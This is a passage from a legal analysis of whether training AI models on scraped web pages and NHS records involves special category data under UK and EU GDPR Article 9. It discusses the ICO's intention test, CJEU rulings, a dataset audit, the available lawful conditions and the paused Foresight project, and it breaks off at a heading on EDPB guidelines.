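On this test, pretraining on a page about a man called Mohammed Iqbal doesn't turn his name into special category data. The model learns a statistical association between names and religions, but the developer isn't trying to infer Mr Iqbal's religion. By contrast, a developer that estimates the politics of each named forum user to balance left and right in the training set intends to make inferences about individuals. It needs an Article 9 condition even if its estimates are often wrong.

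Some models learn to put people into groups, such as users who are likely to be depressed. The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making, *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, says that data protection law applies when a system links a group inference to a specific person, including during development, when the model trains on people's data.

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data* describes an earlier version of the guidance, which treated an inference as special category data if the controller could make it with "a reasonable degree of certainty", but not if it was an "educated guess". Inferences the controller intended to make counted however uncertain they were. The ICO dropped the emphasis on certainty in April 2024 and said that its underlying policy had not changed. But the new wording looks more favourable to developers that scrape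 without any interest in individuals, because under the old version a page with a reliable clue to someone's religion could fall within Article 9 whatever the developer's purpose.

Without a limit such as an intention test, a plumber's customer list would need an Article 9 condition because it contains surnames. The test also focuses on the controllers most likely to discriminate. But intentions can change after collection, and a leak hurts the person just as much if the developer never meant to infer anything. The ICO partly acknowledges this. Where there is an obvious risk that other people will draw a sensitive inference, it tells controllers to think carefully about fairness and about reducing that risk, even though they don't need an Article 9 condition.

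### The EU court's broader reading

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different approach in *OT*, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but a reader who sees that a man's spouse has a male name, such as Jonas, can infer something about both men's sexual orientation.

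The court held that data falls under Article 9 even if it reveals sexual orientation only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". Article 9 refers to data "concerning" sexual orientation, which suggests a closer link than "revealing" does. The court rejected this distinction because the GDPR's definition of data "concerning health" itself uses the word "reveal", and because a narrow reading would undermine the strong protection that Article 9 is meant to provide. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* presents the narrower reading as one the court could have adopted, because Max, Alex and Pat are only names, and they indicate a person's gender with varying reliability.

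In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU (2023) considered how Meta collected records of Facebook users' visits to other websites and linked them to their accounts. Some of those websites related to Article 9 categories, as a political party's site would. The court held that Article 9 applies where the processing "allows information falling within one of those categories to be revealed", about the user or anyone else. In a further passage, quoted by DLA Piper (2023), it said the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the controller is trying to obtain sensitive information, which conflicts directly with the ICO's test.

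The third case, *Lindenapotheke*, was about a German pharmacist who sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had suggested that the order data was not health data (Fratini, 2024), but the court disagreed. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), explains that a customer's name, address and choice of medicine can together reveal something about health. The data counts as health data if the customer probably intends to take the medicine, and it still counts if the order is for someone else. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR* says there must be a link between the product, its use and an identifiable person.

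In all three cases, the sensitive fact could be inferred in one short step from data about a known person: a spouse's name, a visit to a particular kind of website, or a medicine with a known use. HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* calls the court's interpretation "extremely broad", and it is open to the objection that almost anything can reveal something to a determined reader. The court has not held in these cases that a surname alone is special category data, and it may yet set a limit that excludes surnames alone.

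### What the EU rulings count for in the UK

None of the three rulings binds UK courts and tribunals, which may have regard to CJEU decisions made after the end of 2020 where relevant but need not follow them (section 6 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018). Some older rulings carry more weight, including *Lindqvist* (2003), which the CJEU cited in *OT*. Lower UK courts generally still follow it, although the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from it. *Lindqvist* held that a web page mentioning a colleague's injured foot and sick leave contained health data, and that the term needs a wide interpretation. It doesn't settle the question about inferences, since the page stated the injury outright.

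A UK judge could therefore adopt the ICO's test but wouldn't have to, because the ICO's guidance isn't binding either. The relevant words of Article 9 are the same in the UK and EU versions of the GDPR, so the CJEU's argument from "concerning" and "reveal" can also be made in a UK court. Its argument from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is weaker there because the Charter is no longer part of UK law, though the Human Rights Act also protects private life.

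The wording of Article 9 supports another argument against the ICO's intention test. Biometric data counts as special category data only when used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, so the controller's purpose is part of the definition. The other eight categories contain no such phrase. Parliament could have used similar wording if it had wanted purpose to decide whether data reveals a person's religion. This argument seems strong, and a claimant is likely to raise it against a developer that relies heavily on the intention test.

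Many developers also fall under the EU GDPR because they have offices or users in the EU. The CJEU's reading binds them, and a developer that trains one model from one crawl can't easily apply the ICO's test to that data for UK purposes alone.

### Six hard examples

A politician's party is special category data on both readings. A page stating that someone is a Green MP clearly reveals her political opinions, even though she has made them public herself. Publication affects only whether the developer can use the exception for data people have published themselves. An encyclopaedia's articles on living politicians therefore contain a lot of special category data.

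Whether a union leaflet counts as special category data about its author depends on how it names them. "Dan Okafor, branch secretary" reveals his membership clearly enough for the ICO, since branch officers are normally members. The credit "Words by Dan Okafor" isn't clear enough, because the union could have hired him as a copywriter, so the ICO's test would leave that leaflet outside Article 9 unless the developer meant to infer his membership. The CJEU would be more likely to treat it as special category data, because he probably is a member and a probability was enough in *Lindenapotheke*.

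The ICO says explicitly that a business needs no Article 9 condition just to hold names on a customer database, even if some surnames suggest ethnicity. The CJEU's reasoning, taken literally, would cover many surnames, because a reader can deduce a likely origin from them. A court would have good reason to resist that result, since Article 9 would then apply to most pages that name anyone.

A wedding photograph with a caption naming two grooms falls under Article 9 on either reading, because it is the ICO's example of Mr X and Mr Y with a photograph added. Awkwardly, the same logic seems to cover a caption naming a bride and a groom, since Article 9 protects sexual orientation of every kind. The ICO does not discuss this. If the ceremony is in a Hindu temple, the couple's religion can be inferred as it was from the place of worship, and here the two readings probably give different answers.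 The couple's faces aren't biometric data unless somebody makes templates of them.

A novel based on a real illness may contain no personal data. If the novelist modelled her heroine on a sister who has died, the novel contains no personal data about the sister, because the UK GDPR protects only living people. If she drew on her own bipolar disorder, the ICO would probably not treat the novel as health data, because it doesn't state anything about her. But if she told an interviewer where the story came from, the interview is clearly health data, and a reader who combines the two texts can learn from the novel about her treatment and her time in hospital. This is the kind of cross-referencing the CJEU had in mind. The developer may hold both texts without knowing that they are connected.

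A chatbot conversation about symptoms may or may not be special category data. "My left hand has been numb for a week" is health data about the user. When Reeve's brother pastes in her post, the conversation is health data about her. "What causes numbness in the hand?" is harder to classify, because the user may be a medical student. For the ICO, the answer depends on what the company does with the question. In *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), the ICO tells organisations to work out which inferences influence the adverts people see, and whether special category data is involved. A company that picks adverts on the assumption that the user is ill meets the intention test, but one that only trains on the question probably doesn't. The CJEU's reasoning on medicines would cover the question in both cases, provided the company can link it to an identifiable user and the user is probably asking for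 a personal reason.

### What an audit of one training set found

Developers seldom let outsiders inspect their training data, so auditors have examined public datasets instead. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned web images. Its curators released it for research in April 2023 and warned that it very probably contained sensitive data. It is unclear which commercial models were trained on it, but it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, which was used to train Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

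Hong and colleagues took a random sample of 12.8 million items, or 0.1% of the dataset. They ran software that flags names and other personal details in the captions and in text visible in the images. They then searched the flagged items for words about religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and checked the matches by hand because the software made many mistakes.

The 142 confirmed items each linked a full name to at least one of these traits: 81 disclosed race or ethnicity, 42 religion and 22 sexual orientation, with a few disclosing more than one. All but three of the images showed a face. Eight of the 22 items on sexual orientation came from news sites, including a picture of a school student at a queer event, which the student had given to a reporter. Many of the items on race and religion concerned celebrities or religious leaders, so not all 142 items revealed something private.

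The researchers also found health data, including a photograph of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. The software flagged about 8,900 captions as medical, but an unknown number of these were false alarms, and the researchers did not produce a confirmed total for health data. They also found passports, credit cards and social security numbers, which mostly fall outside Article 9.

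Hong and colleagues' most careful measurement was of CVs. A keyword search found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible CVs or cover letters and not obvious fakes. They matched 168 of these to a person online, requiring at least three shared details such as a job title or university. Some of these CVs disclosed religion, ethnicity or disability. From the 168, they estimated that the full dataset holds between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents.

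The number of special category items in the audit depends heavily on the legal test. The 142 items state the trait in words, so they are roughly what the ICO would count as clear. The software also flagged names in 1.3 million captions in the same sample. Many of those flags were wrong, but if a surname suggesting ethnicity were enough, the count would be thousands of times higher.

The estimate depends on how much the search misses. If auditors confirm *k* items in a sample that makes up a fraction *f* of the dataset, and their search catches a share *r* of the relevant items, the estimated total is *k* / (*f* × *r*). For the CVs, *k* is 168 and *f* is 0.001, so the estimate is 168,000 if the search caught every CV in the sample and 672,000 if it caught only a quarter of them. The range of 136,000 to 200,000 accounts for sampling error but not for missed items, so the researchers treat their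 figures as a lower bound. They searched mainly in English, and they could not match a CV to someone whose profile was private.

A sample also cannot establish that something is absent. If auditors check *n* random items and find none of a certain kind, they can be 95% confident only that such items make up less than about 3/*n* of the dataset. For example, if they checked 12.8 million items from CommonPool and found no psychiatric reports, the full dataset could still contain 3,000 of them.

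CommonPool's contents also change over time because it is distributed as a list of links. By April 2025, 21.4% of the sampled images could no longer be downloaded, so a developer that downloaded them in 2023 may hold images the auditors never saw. Some CVs appeared on several image-hosting sites, so the same person could be counted more than once.

Hong and colleagues conclude that any large scraped dataset may contain personal data, which is a safer claim than a rate would be. CommonPool's captions are short descriptions of pictures, whereas Reeve's post is a thousand words about her illness, so we can't infer much from the rate in CommonPool about how many posts like hers are in the text that trains a chatbot. Someone would have to sample a developer's own text to find out.

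## The legal conditions that could permit training on special category data

Article 9 lists ten conditions, and a controller needs only one for each use of special category data. Jameson writes that none applies "neatly or generally" to model development. But one condition might cover part of a web crawl, or several together might cover most of it.

Much depends on who wrote a page. In another invented example, Martin Dyer, a postman in Swansea, posts on a public forum under his own name about his depression and the tablets he takes for it. His sister Elaine later names him on the same forum and describes how his illness has affected the family. Another website then copies Martin's post, including his name, to sell adverts. A crawler saves all three pages, each of which contains health data about Martin.

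### Explicit consent

Consent under the UK GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For Article 9 it must also be explicit, meaning the person confirms it in an express statement. A person could do this by ticking an empty box beside a sentence about training on health information, but not by continuing to use a website. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it.

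Explicit consent works best for data from chatbot users. A developer can ask each user for permission to train on their conversations, "including anything you tell us about your health", and leave out everyone who declines. It should still serve those who decline, because consent is unlikely to be freely given if refusing means losing a service that doesn't need the data. A user's consent covers what they type about themselves but not what they type about a friend's health, because they can't consent for the friend.

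Training that took place before Martin withdrew his consent remains lawful, but the developer must leave his conversations out of the next run. To do this, it has to keep a record linking each conversation to its author, even though it would otherwise have good reason to remove that link early.

To get consent for scraped pages, the developer would have to find Martin, write to him and wait for him to agree. HCR Law's *ICO guidance on generative AI key findings and implications* summarises the ICO's 2024 view that consent is unrealistic as a lawful basis for scraping. That view concerned Article 6, and Article 9 sets a stricter standard. A clause about "third-party use of content" in the forum's terms of service isn't valid consent under Article 9, because it is neither specific nor explicit. If the forum allows crawlers, that isn't Martin's consent either, because the site owner made that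 choice.

The forum could instead ask its members for explicit consent to AI training and license the posts of those who agree. That would cover Martin's post but not Elaine's, and the site that copied Martin's post has no way to ask him. The 2025 Act also lets people consent to an area of scientific research when the researchers can't yet specify every purpose. This helps studies with volunteers, though someone still has to ask for their consent.

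### Data "manifestly made public" by the person

Developers that scrape have an interest in the condition for data which the person concerned has manifestly made public. It has no necessity test, and it doesn't require a matching condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 or a policy document. The developer must still satisfy Article 6 and treat people fairly.

The word "manifestly" sets a high standard. The ICO's guidance on the conditions requires an unmistakably deliberate act by the person. It advises great caution with social media posts, because someone may write for friends without realising that their posts are public by default. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU likewise looked for an explicit choice, made with full knowledge, to open the data to an unlimited number of people. Martin's post fits both tests well, since anyone can read the forum and he signed his name.

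This condition depends on whether he made the information public, not on why, so it can be met even if he was writing for other people with depression and not for an AI company. His expectations matter instead to the balancing test under Article 6.

Pseudonyms are a more serious difficulty. If Martin had posted as "greyheron71", he would have disclosed that somebody is depressed, but arguably not that he is. The post would still be personal data if the developer, or anyone else using reasonable means, could identify him from his other posts. But it would be hard to argue that he had manifestly made his own depression public, because many people use pseudonyms on health forums precisely to avoid doing so.

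Elaine's post about Martin doesn't meet the condition that the person has manifestly made the data public, because she published the information and he didn't. Where she repeats facts he has already posted, the developer could argue that he made those facts public himself. It couldn't argue this about his week in hospital, which only she mentions.

A developer might cite *NT1 & NT2 v Google* (2018), in which two businessmen asked the High Court to make Google remove links to reports of their old convictions. The court applied a similar condition in the Data Protection Act 1998, which covered information made public "as a result of steps deliberately taken" by the person. It held that the convictions met this condition because someone who commits an offence risks a public trial. But Martin took no comparable step that led to Elaine's post, and the current wording is narrower because it requires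 the person to have made the data public themselves.

The copy of Martin's post probably qualifies, because the condition concerns the information and not the page it appears on. If he then deletes the original, the developer could still argue that he once made the information public, but he has now tried to take it back. A developer whose crawler finds only the copy can't tell whether Martin wrote the post or has since deleted it, yet the controller must be able to demonstrate that its condition applies.

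People who write about themselves also write about others. If Martin mentions that his mother had the same illness, the legal condition covers his diagnosis but not hers.

Suppose that on 60% of the three million pages of special category data in the earlier example, the authors describe only themselves, openly and deliberately. The other 1.2 million pages fail the test. A developer that wanted to keep the first group would need software to tell the two apart. If the software wrongly passed 5% of the second group, 60,000 pages would remain in the training set without a condition, and Article 9 makes no exception for sorting errors.

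### Substantial public interest

To rely on substantial public interest in the UK, a developer must meet one of the 23 specific conditions in Part 2 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act, as section 10 requires. These conditions range from preventing fraud to anti-doping in sport, and none mentions training AI. They apply regardless of who wrote a page. A developer could argue that a model serves the public because millions of people use it for medical, legal and educational questions, but that isn't enough on its own.

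The condition for statutory and government purposes is the broadest, but the processing must be necessary for a function given to someone by law, or for a function of the Crown or a government department. Private developers normally have no such function, unlike NHS England.

The equality condition is more useful to developers. It allows processing that is necessary to review whether different groups receive equal treatment, with the aim of promoting equality. For example, a developer could use health data to check whether its model gives worse careers advice to people who mention depression, as long as it didn't take decisions about particular individuals or risk causing them substantial damage or distress. The condition covers ethnicity, religious or philosophical belief, health and sexual orientation, but not political opinions or trade union membership. People can also give the developer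 written notice to stop processing their data.

That supports testing for bias, but not collecting billions of pages to teach a model English.

Safeguarding could justify another narrow project, such as training a program to recognise when a chatbot user is at risk of suicide, using posts like Martin's as examples. Schedule 1 permits processing that is necessary to protect a child or at-risk adult from harm, if there is a substantial public interest and the controller can't reasonably be expected to obtain consent. The condition refers to protecting "an individual", so the developer could argue that it covers training on Martin's post to protect somebody else. That argument is credible, though a tribunal might read the condition more narrowly.

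Safeguarding does not make it necessary to pretrain on health data, even if, as the developer might argue, a good suicide detector has to be built on a good general model. The developer could filter health data out of the pretraining text and then fine-tune the detector on a small, carefully chosen set of posts, which would be less intrusive. Under that argument, any company could also collect anything, as long as one of the model's eventual uses was on the list.

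Another condition covers preventing or detecting unlawful acts, but it applies only where asking for consent would prejudice that purpose. A bank that trains a model on suspected fraudsters' messages might meet this requirement. Asking someone for permission to use an ordinary post would be inconvenient for a developer, but it wouldn't prejudice the prevention or detection of an unlawful act.

### Research and statistics

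Paragraph 4 of Schedule 1 sets out the research condition. The processing must be necessary for scientific or historical research, archiving or statistics. It must also follow the statutory safeguards and be in the public interest.

The 2025 Act defines scientific research broadly, covering commercial work and expressly including technological development. While the Act was a bill, the House of Lords voted to add a public interest test to this definition, but the Commons removed it. The Act did not change the separate public interest requirement in paragraph 4. A company lab can therefore call its work scientific research without showing that it is in the public interest, but it must show this to use special category data under the paragraph 4 condition.

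The safeguards are now in Articles 84A to 84D of the UK GDPR. Researchers must use data that doesn't identify people wherever that would serve their purpose, and must limit the data they use, for example by replacing names with codes. They may not process data in a way that is likely to cause substantial damage or distress to a data subject. They also may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, except in approved medical research.

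A lab that studied how people write about depression before they seek treatment could probably meet all of these requirements. It would collect posts from several forums, including Elaine's and the copied page, replace the names with codes, publish its findings and delete the text.

To defend pretraining as research, a developer would have to use different grounds. It could argue that nobody knows in advance what a larger model will be able to do, that each run tests a hypothesis about data or design, and that it publishes some of the results. This is a fair description of some experimental runs. But using scientific methods doesn't turn a production process into research, so the argument is much less convincing for the tenth update of a commercial chatbot, especially if the company set the launch date before it started scraping.

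Necessity is also hard to show. The developer has to explain why the research needs Martin's diagnosis linked to his name, when a study of language models could often use text that contains neither.

The statute doesn't settle whether the risk of distress should be judged for each person or across the whole dataset. Suppose that each of the three million sensitive pages has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing someone substantial distress, perhaps because a colleague gets the model to repeat it. Harm to any one person is very unlikely, but the developer should expect about 30 cases across the whole crawl. The safeguard refers to distress to "a data subject", which a claimant could read as covering harm to anybody in the dataset. The developer would answer that no large study could go ahead on this reading. A court might look for a position between the two, but a developer shouldn't assume that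 it can judge the risk one person at a time.

A developer might prefer to rely on statistical purposes, because a language model holds statistical information about which tokens tend to follow which. The 2025 Act defines these purposes as surveys or the production of statistical results, where the resulting information is aggregate data that isn't personal data. The controller also must not use the data or the results for decisions about the people concerned. If a model can reproduce part of Martin's post, at least some of the result isn't aggregate, and the developer can't know before training which pages the model will memorise.

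### The remaining conditions

Six conditions remain, and each has a much narrower use.

| Condition | What it permits | Why it doesn't cover general training |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, social security and social protection | Using data to meet legal duties or exercise legal rights in these fields, such as paying sick pay | The developer has no such duty towards Martin |
| Vital interests | Protecting someone's life when the person can't consent, such as an unconscious patient | Martin can consent, and there is no emergency |
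| Not-for-profit bodies | A party, church, union or similar body using data about its members and regular contacts | Martin has no such link with the developer |
| Legal claims | Using data to bring or defend a claim | A developer facing a lawsuit could keep the crawl as evidence, but not train on it |
| Health or social care | Diagnosis, treatment or running services, under a professional or legal duty of confidentiality | A hospital might improve its own triage this way, but a web scrape is not patient care |
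| Public health | Work such as tracking an epidemic, under a health professional or someone with a duty of confidentiality | A general chatbot has no specific public health purpose |

Separately from these conditions, the Data Protection Act has an exemption from Article 9 for journalistic, academic, artistic and literary work. The controller must be working towards publication, and must reasonably believe both that publishing is in the public interest and that complying with Article 9 would be incompatible with its purpose. A newspaper could rely on this exemption to report a minister's illness, but a developer that buys the newspaper's archive for training would struggle to, because it isn't preparing to publish the report.

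A developer may combine conditions, using consent for its users' conversations and the public-data condition for Martin's own post. No condition covers Elaine's post if the purpose is a general commercial model, and a raw crawl has no label that separates her page from Martin's. Jameson's description is therefore accurate for a developer that keeps everything it scrapes, but a developer that can sort its data or has a narrower purpose has more options.

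### Foresight, a model trained deliberately on health records

A developer that sets out to use health data can choose a condition in advance and design the project around it. The largest UK example is Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on records held by NHS England.

According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data came from about 57 million people and contained over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, or roughly 175 per person. There were more than 40,000 types of event, including admissions, diagnoses, procedures and medications. Foresight learns much like a chatbot, but it predicts the next medical event in a patient's history instead of the next word.

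The researchers worked in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computing system that lets approved people analyse data without taking it away. The trained model stays there too. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the records or the model.

NHS England argued that it didn't need an Article 9 condition. DESIblitz quotes a spokesperson as saying that the training data was anonymised and that "GDPR would therefore not apply". The UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* similarly described data from which "personal information has been stripped away".

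medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO from a campaign group for the confidentiality of health records, disputes this. According to the group, NHS England replaced each patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code but left every other field untouched. This is pseudonymisation, and the ICO's guidance treats pseudonymised data as personal data. The group's example is a woman who has given birth three times. The dates of the births are almost certainly unique to her, and the code links them to every other diagnosis in her record.

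Rough arithmetic supports the example. England has about 1,500 births a day. If those mothers' next births are spread over about 1,500 later days, each pair of dates will match about one mother at most, and a third date will almost always leave a single record. Someone who knew when her children were born could then find the rest of her history. NHS England also had a weak case for denying that it could identify people, because it holds the original records. In the DSG case, the Court of Appeal looked at what the company holding the data could do.

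If the records were personal data, NHS England could have relied on several conditions. Research was the obvious one, since academics were working in a controlled setting on a question of public benefit. The conditions for public health, health care management and statutory functions were also possible. NHS England did not name a condition in its case study or its statements to the trade press.

The main objections to Foresight concerned purpose and approval. The GP records in the dataset came from an emergency collection that NHS Digital, which later merged into NHS England, set up in 2020 for work on Covid-19. But the publicity in May 2025 described more general uses, such as predicting hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the British Medical Association (BMA) said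 that GPs "were not aware" that anyone was using the Covid data to train an AI model. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners, objected to the use of data "beyond its scope".

A research condition would not have answered this objection, because a controller that collects data for one purpose still has to justify using it for another. If the collection was lawful only for Covid research, using the data to build a general predictor of heart attacks fell outside that purpose.

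NHS England defended the approval process by stating that an advisory group representing GPs had reviewed the data sharing agreement, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). medConfidential found no record that the group had ever considered Foresight. Both accounts can be true because the agreement covered a wider programme on Covid and heart disease. The advisers discussed that programme in June 2020 and July 2021, and Foresight began under the agreement in 2023. A board at Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity that coordinated researchers' access, appears to have approved the model itself.

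Whether the NHS could set aside patients' opt-outs also depended on the purpose of the work. DESIblitz reports that the dataset excluded people who had told their GP not to share their records, but not people who had used other opt-outs. medConfidential accepts that the NHS could legitimately set aside the national opt-out for pandemic work, but that justification would not apply if Foresight was not pandemic work. The House of Lords Library gives the opt-out rate as 5.69% in July 2026, which would be more than three million people in a population of 57 million.

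NHS England paused the Foresight project in June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it. The joint IT committee of the two GP bodies had asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO. According to medConfidential, NHS England also ended the approval route that Foresight had used and sent other pending projects to its independent Advisory Group for Data, which at first declined to support most of them.

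The ICO's conclusions are hard to establish. In September 2025 the ICO (2025) logged a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight and withheld part of the information. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* describes the outcome, but the group is openly hostile to the project and had briefed the ICO against it. According to this account, the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the controller, accepted that Foresight was a Covid project, and found that the team hadn't followed NHS England's rules. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that the researchers and the ICO now agree that the records are personal data, and that the investigation report doesn't seem to be public.

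In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint. As medConfidential quotes it, they had trained several versions of the model before the pause, including one on the full dataset, and had tested its predictions of Covid outcomes. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. According to medConfidential, the researchers have not applied for fresh approval and the project is still paused.

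### What ministers and Parliament could change

Ministers have already widened the permitted uses of the pandemic GP records. *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*, by medConfidential, describes a 2026 direction that allows UK Biobank, a large medical research database, to receive them. Such a direction changes what NHS England may do with one collection but doesn't alter Article 9. Other Covid-era datasets may need similar treatment. According to NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2026), officials briefed the Advisory Group for Data in June on which of them required a different direction.

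Each GP practice is currently the controller for its own patients' records, but Ali (2026) warns in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* of a proposal to move control from clinicians to politicians. This would change who decides whether to share Martin's medical record for training, but a developer would still need an Article 9 condition to use it.

The 2025 Act's power to add new kinds of data to the protected list offers no way to permit training on Martin's health data, because ministers can't use it to relax the conditions for the nine existing categories. Section 74 of the Act placed the power in Article 11A of the UK GDPR, and both Houses must approve any regulations made under it. Ministers could add recordings of brain activity, for example. They can later alter or remove the kinds they have added, and they can decide which Article 9 conditions apply to those kinds.

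Ministers could use the older power in section 10 of the Data Protection Act to add a condition for AI training. The same power lets them vary the conditions already in Schedule 1, although they can remove only those that earlier regulations added. They could therefore loosen the public interest requirement for research instead of writing a new condition. They must consult the ICO first.

A new condition added to Part 2 of Schedule 1 under this power would still have to comply with Article 9, which requires the processing to be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The rules must also be proportionate and include specific measures to protect people. A regulation that simply allowed developers to train on any public web page would be easy to challenge on those grounds, and on the right to private life under the Human Rights Act. A court can quash regulations that go beyond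 the power Parliament gave.

A narrower condition would have a better chance. It might cover sensitive data that a developer hadn't sought, provided the developer had filtered its crawl to a stated standard, deleted what the filter found and tested whether the finished model repeated the rest. Elaine's post could then lawfully be in a training set if the filter had missed it. Developers would have a rule they could follow, and the ICO would have something specific to enforce. But Martin would lose a prohibition that currently protects him however well a company's filter works, and companies that scraped first would get the law they wanted.

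Parliament could go further and pass an Act that adds an eleventh condition to Article 9 or narrows the definition of health data. A court can't quash an Act of Parliament. It could only declare the Act incompatible with human rights and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

Either kind of change would normally apply only from the date it came into force. A developer that copied Elaine's post in 2024 could not use a condition created in 2027 to defend the copying, but it might be able to rely on that condition for later training on the same page.

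## Sensitive data collected without intent

No Article 9 condition covers Elaine Dyer's post about her brother's depression if a developer trains a general commercial model on it. The developer's only remaining argument is that the prohibition doesn't fully apply to data it never sought. The best authority for this is a 2019 judgment about search engines. EU regulators have drafted a cautious version of the argument for web scraping, and a German court has accepted a bolder one.

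### Intended, foreseen and residual collection

Collection is intended when the developer wants the sensitive content. A company that scrapes patient forums so that its chatbot can discuss side effects intends to collect health data, even if it has no interest in any particular patient. Collection is foreseen when the developer doesn't want the sensitive content but knows that the crawl will collect some. Residual data is the sensitive data that remains after the developer has tried to exclude it.

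The same page can be both foreseen and residual. In the earlier example, the developer didn't want the 300,000 sensitive pages that its filter missed, but it could have predicted them. If it had run no filter, all three million sensitive pages in that crawl would be incidental but not residual, because it wouldn't have tried to remove any.

It is hard to call collection unintended when the developer foresees it. If one page in a thousand is sensitive, a random crawl of 10,000 pages has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none, and for three billion pages the chance is effectively zero. The developer knows that it will collect health data, though not which pages contain it. English criminal law allows a jury to find that someone intended a result they foresaw as virtually certain, and a claimant might argue the same about a developer that runs a crawler. Data protection law has no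 such rule, but the claimant hardly needs one, because Article 9 prohibits the processing whether or not anyone intended it.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that moment, the Article 9 prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item, unless one of that article's conditions applies (cited in Korff, 2024). Taken literally, this means Elaine's post alone could make a crawl of three billion pages unlawful.

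### What the CJEU decided about search engines

In *GC and Others*, four people asked Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. One link led to a satirical montage about a politician's private life, and another to an article naming a man as a Church of Scientology spokesman. The others led to reports of an investigation into party funding and of a conviction for sexual assaults on minors. Google refused to remove the links, and the French regulator declined to order their removal. France's highest administrative court then asked the CJEU whether the ban on processing sensitive data applied to search engines in the same way as to other controllers.

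If the ban had applied in full, Google would have needed an Article 9 condition before indexing each page, so no general search engine could have run lawfully. If it hadn't applied at all, the four would have lost Article 9's protection. The Advocate General, who advises the court, proposed a middle position. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary of his opinion, the ban couldn't apply to a search engine as if it had put the sensitive data on the page itself, but it did apply to the engine's act of referencing the page.

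The CJEU took a similar approach in *GC v Google* (2019). It held that the ban on processing special category data applies to a search engine operator, but only within "his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator is responsible for listing a page when someone searches for a person's name, but not for the page's existence. Its duty therefore arises when the person asks it to remove the link. It must then check the request, under the regulator's supervision, and normally grant it. It can refuse if, for example, the person manifestly made the information public or the link is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information.

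The court answered the French question by holding that Article 9 applies, so the judgment is not an exemption, though developers sometimes treat it as one. It changed when the operator has to act. It did not settle which exception Google relied on for its processing, and the European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) noted with surprise that nobody ever had. Developers need that answer more than Google did, because they collect the data and train on it before anyone has made a request.

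### How far model training resembles a search engine

To rely on *GC* for model training, a developer has to show that it resembles a search engine in the ways that mattered to the court. A developer running an ordinary pretraining crawl can easily show that, like a search engine, it gathers enormous numbers of pages automatically and without picking out individuals, though this is not true of a project that targets patient forums.

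A developer can also point out that, like Google, it didn't write or publish the pages. Both copy pages, but they use the copies differently. A search engine builds an index that sends readers to the source, so if Elaine corrects her post, they see the correction, and if she deletes it, the link soon stops working. A developer uses the text to make small adjustments to a model's parameters. The model's answers usually don't lead readers back to Elaine's page, and her later corrections don't reach the model.

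Developers also resemble search engines in that neither can check every page in advance, but the similarity is weaker here because developers have more time. A search engine has to index news within minutes to be useful, whereas a developer often has months between crawling and training, and already runs software over every page to remove spam and duplicates. In that time, the developer could also run a program that looks for health data, although this would add to the cost and miss some pages.

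The duty in *GC* also depends on a request. Martin can ask Google to remove the link to Elaine's post because he can find it by searching for his own name. He can't search a developer's training set, so he may never learn that he has anything to complain about.

Even if the person does find out, he may have no way to undo the harm. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the law firm blog Privacy World, argues that the court could be flexible with search engines because de-indexing undoes the harm to a particular person, on request and verifiably, and that a trained model "offers nothing comparable". It also argues that output filters are no substitute, because the data stays in the model's weights and the filter only stops it from showing. That argument depends on what a model retains, which is a separate dispute. But even if a filter were good enough for a chatbot that the developer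 runs itself, it would do little for a model that anyone can download and run without the filter.

The developer can at least delete Elaine's post from its stored crawl and exclude it from the next training run. The comparison with a search engine therefore fits the dataset much better than it fits the model. It gives a developer a reasonable defence for briefly holding a raw crawl while sorting the pages, but a weak defence for training on sensitive pages it could have identified.

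The freedom of information argument is also weaker for training. The court allowed for links that the public needs to find information about a named person. A chatbot also informs people, but it can explain depression without being trained on the fact that Martin Dyer has it.

The CJEU doesn't extend the search engine rule to every large online service. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, someone had posted an advert on an online marketplace falsely offering a woman's sexual services. The court held that the marketplace's operator had to identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them. A marketplace hosts the advert, which makes it more responsible than a search engine that only links to it. A developer that copies a page and trains on it, but publishes nothing from it, doesn't clearly match either.

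### The EDPB's draft guidelines

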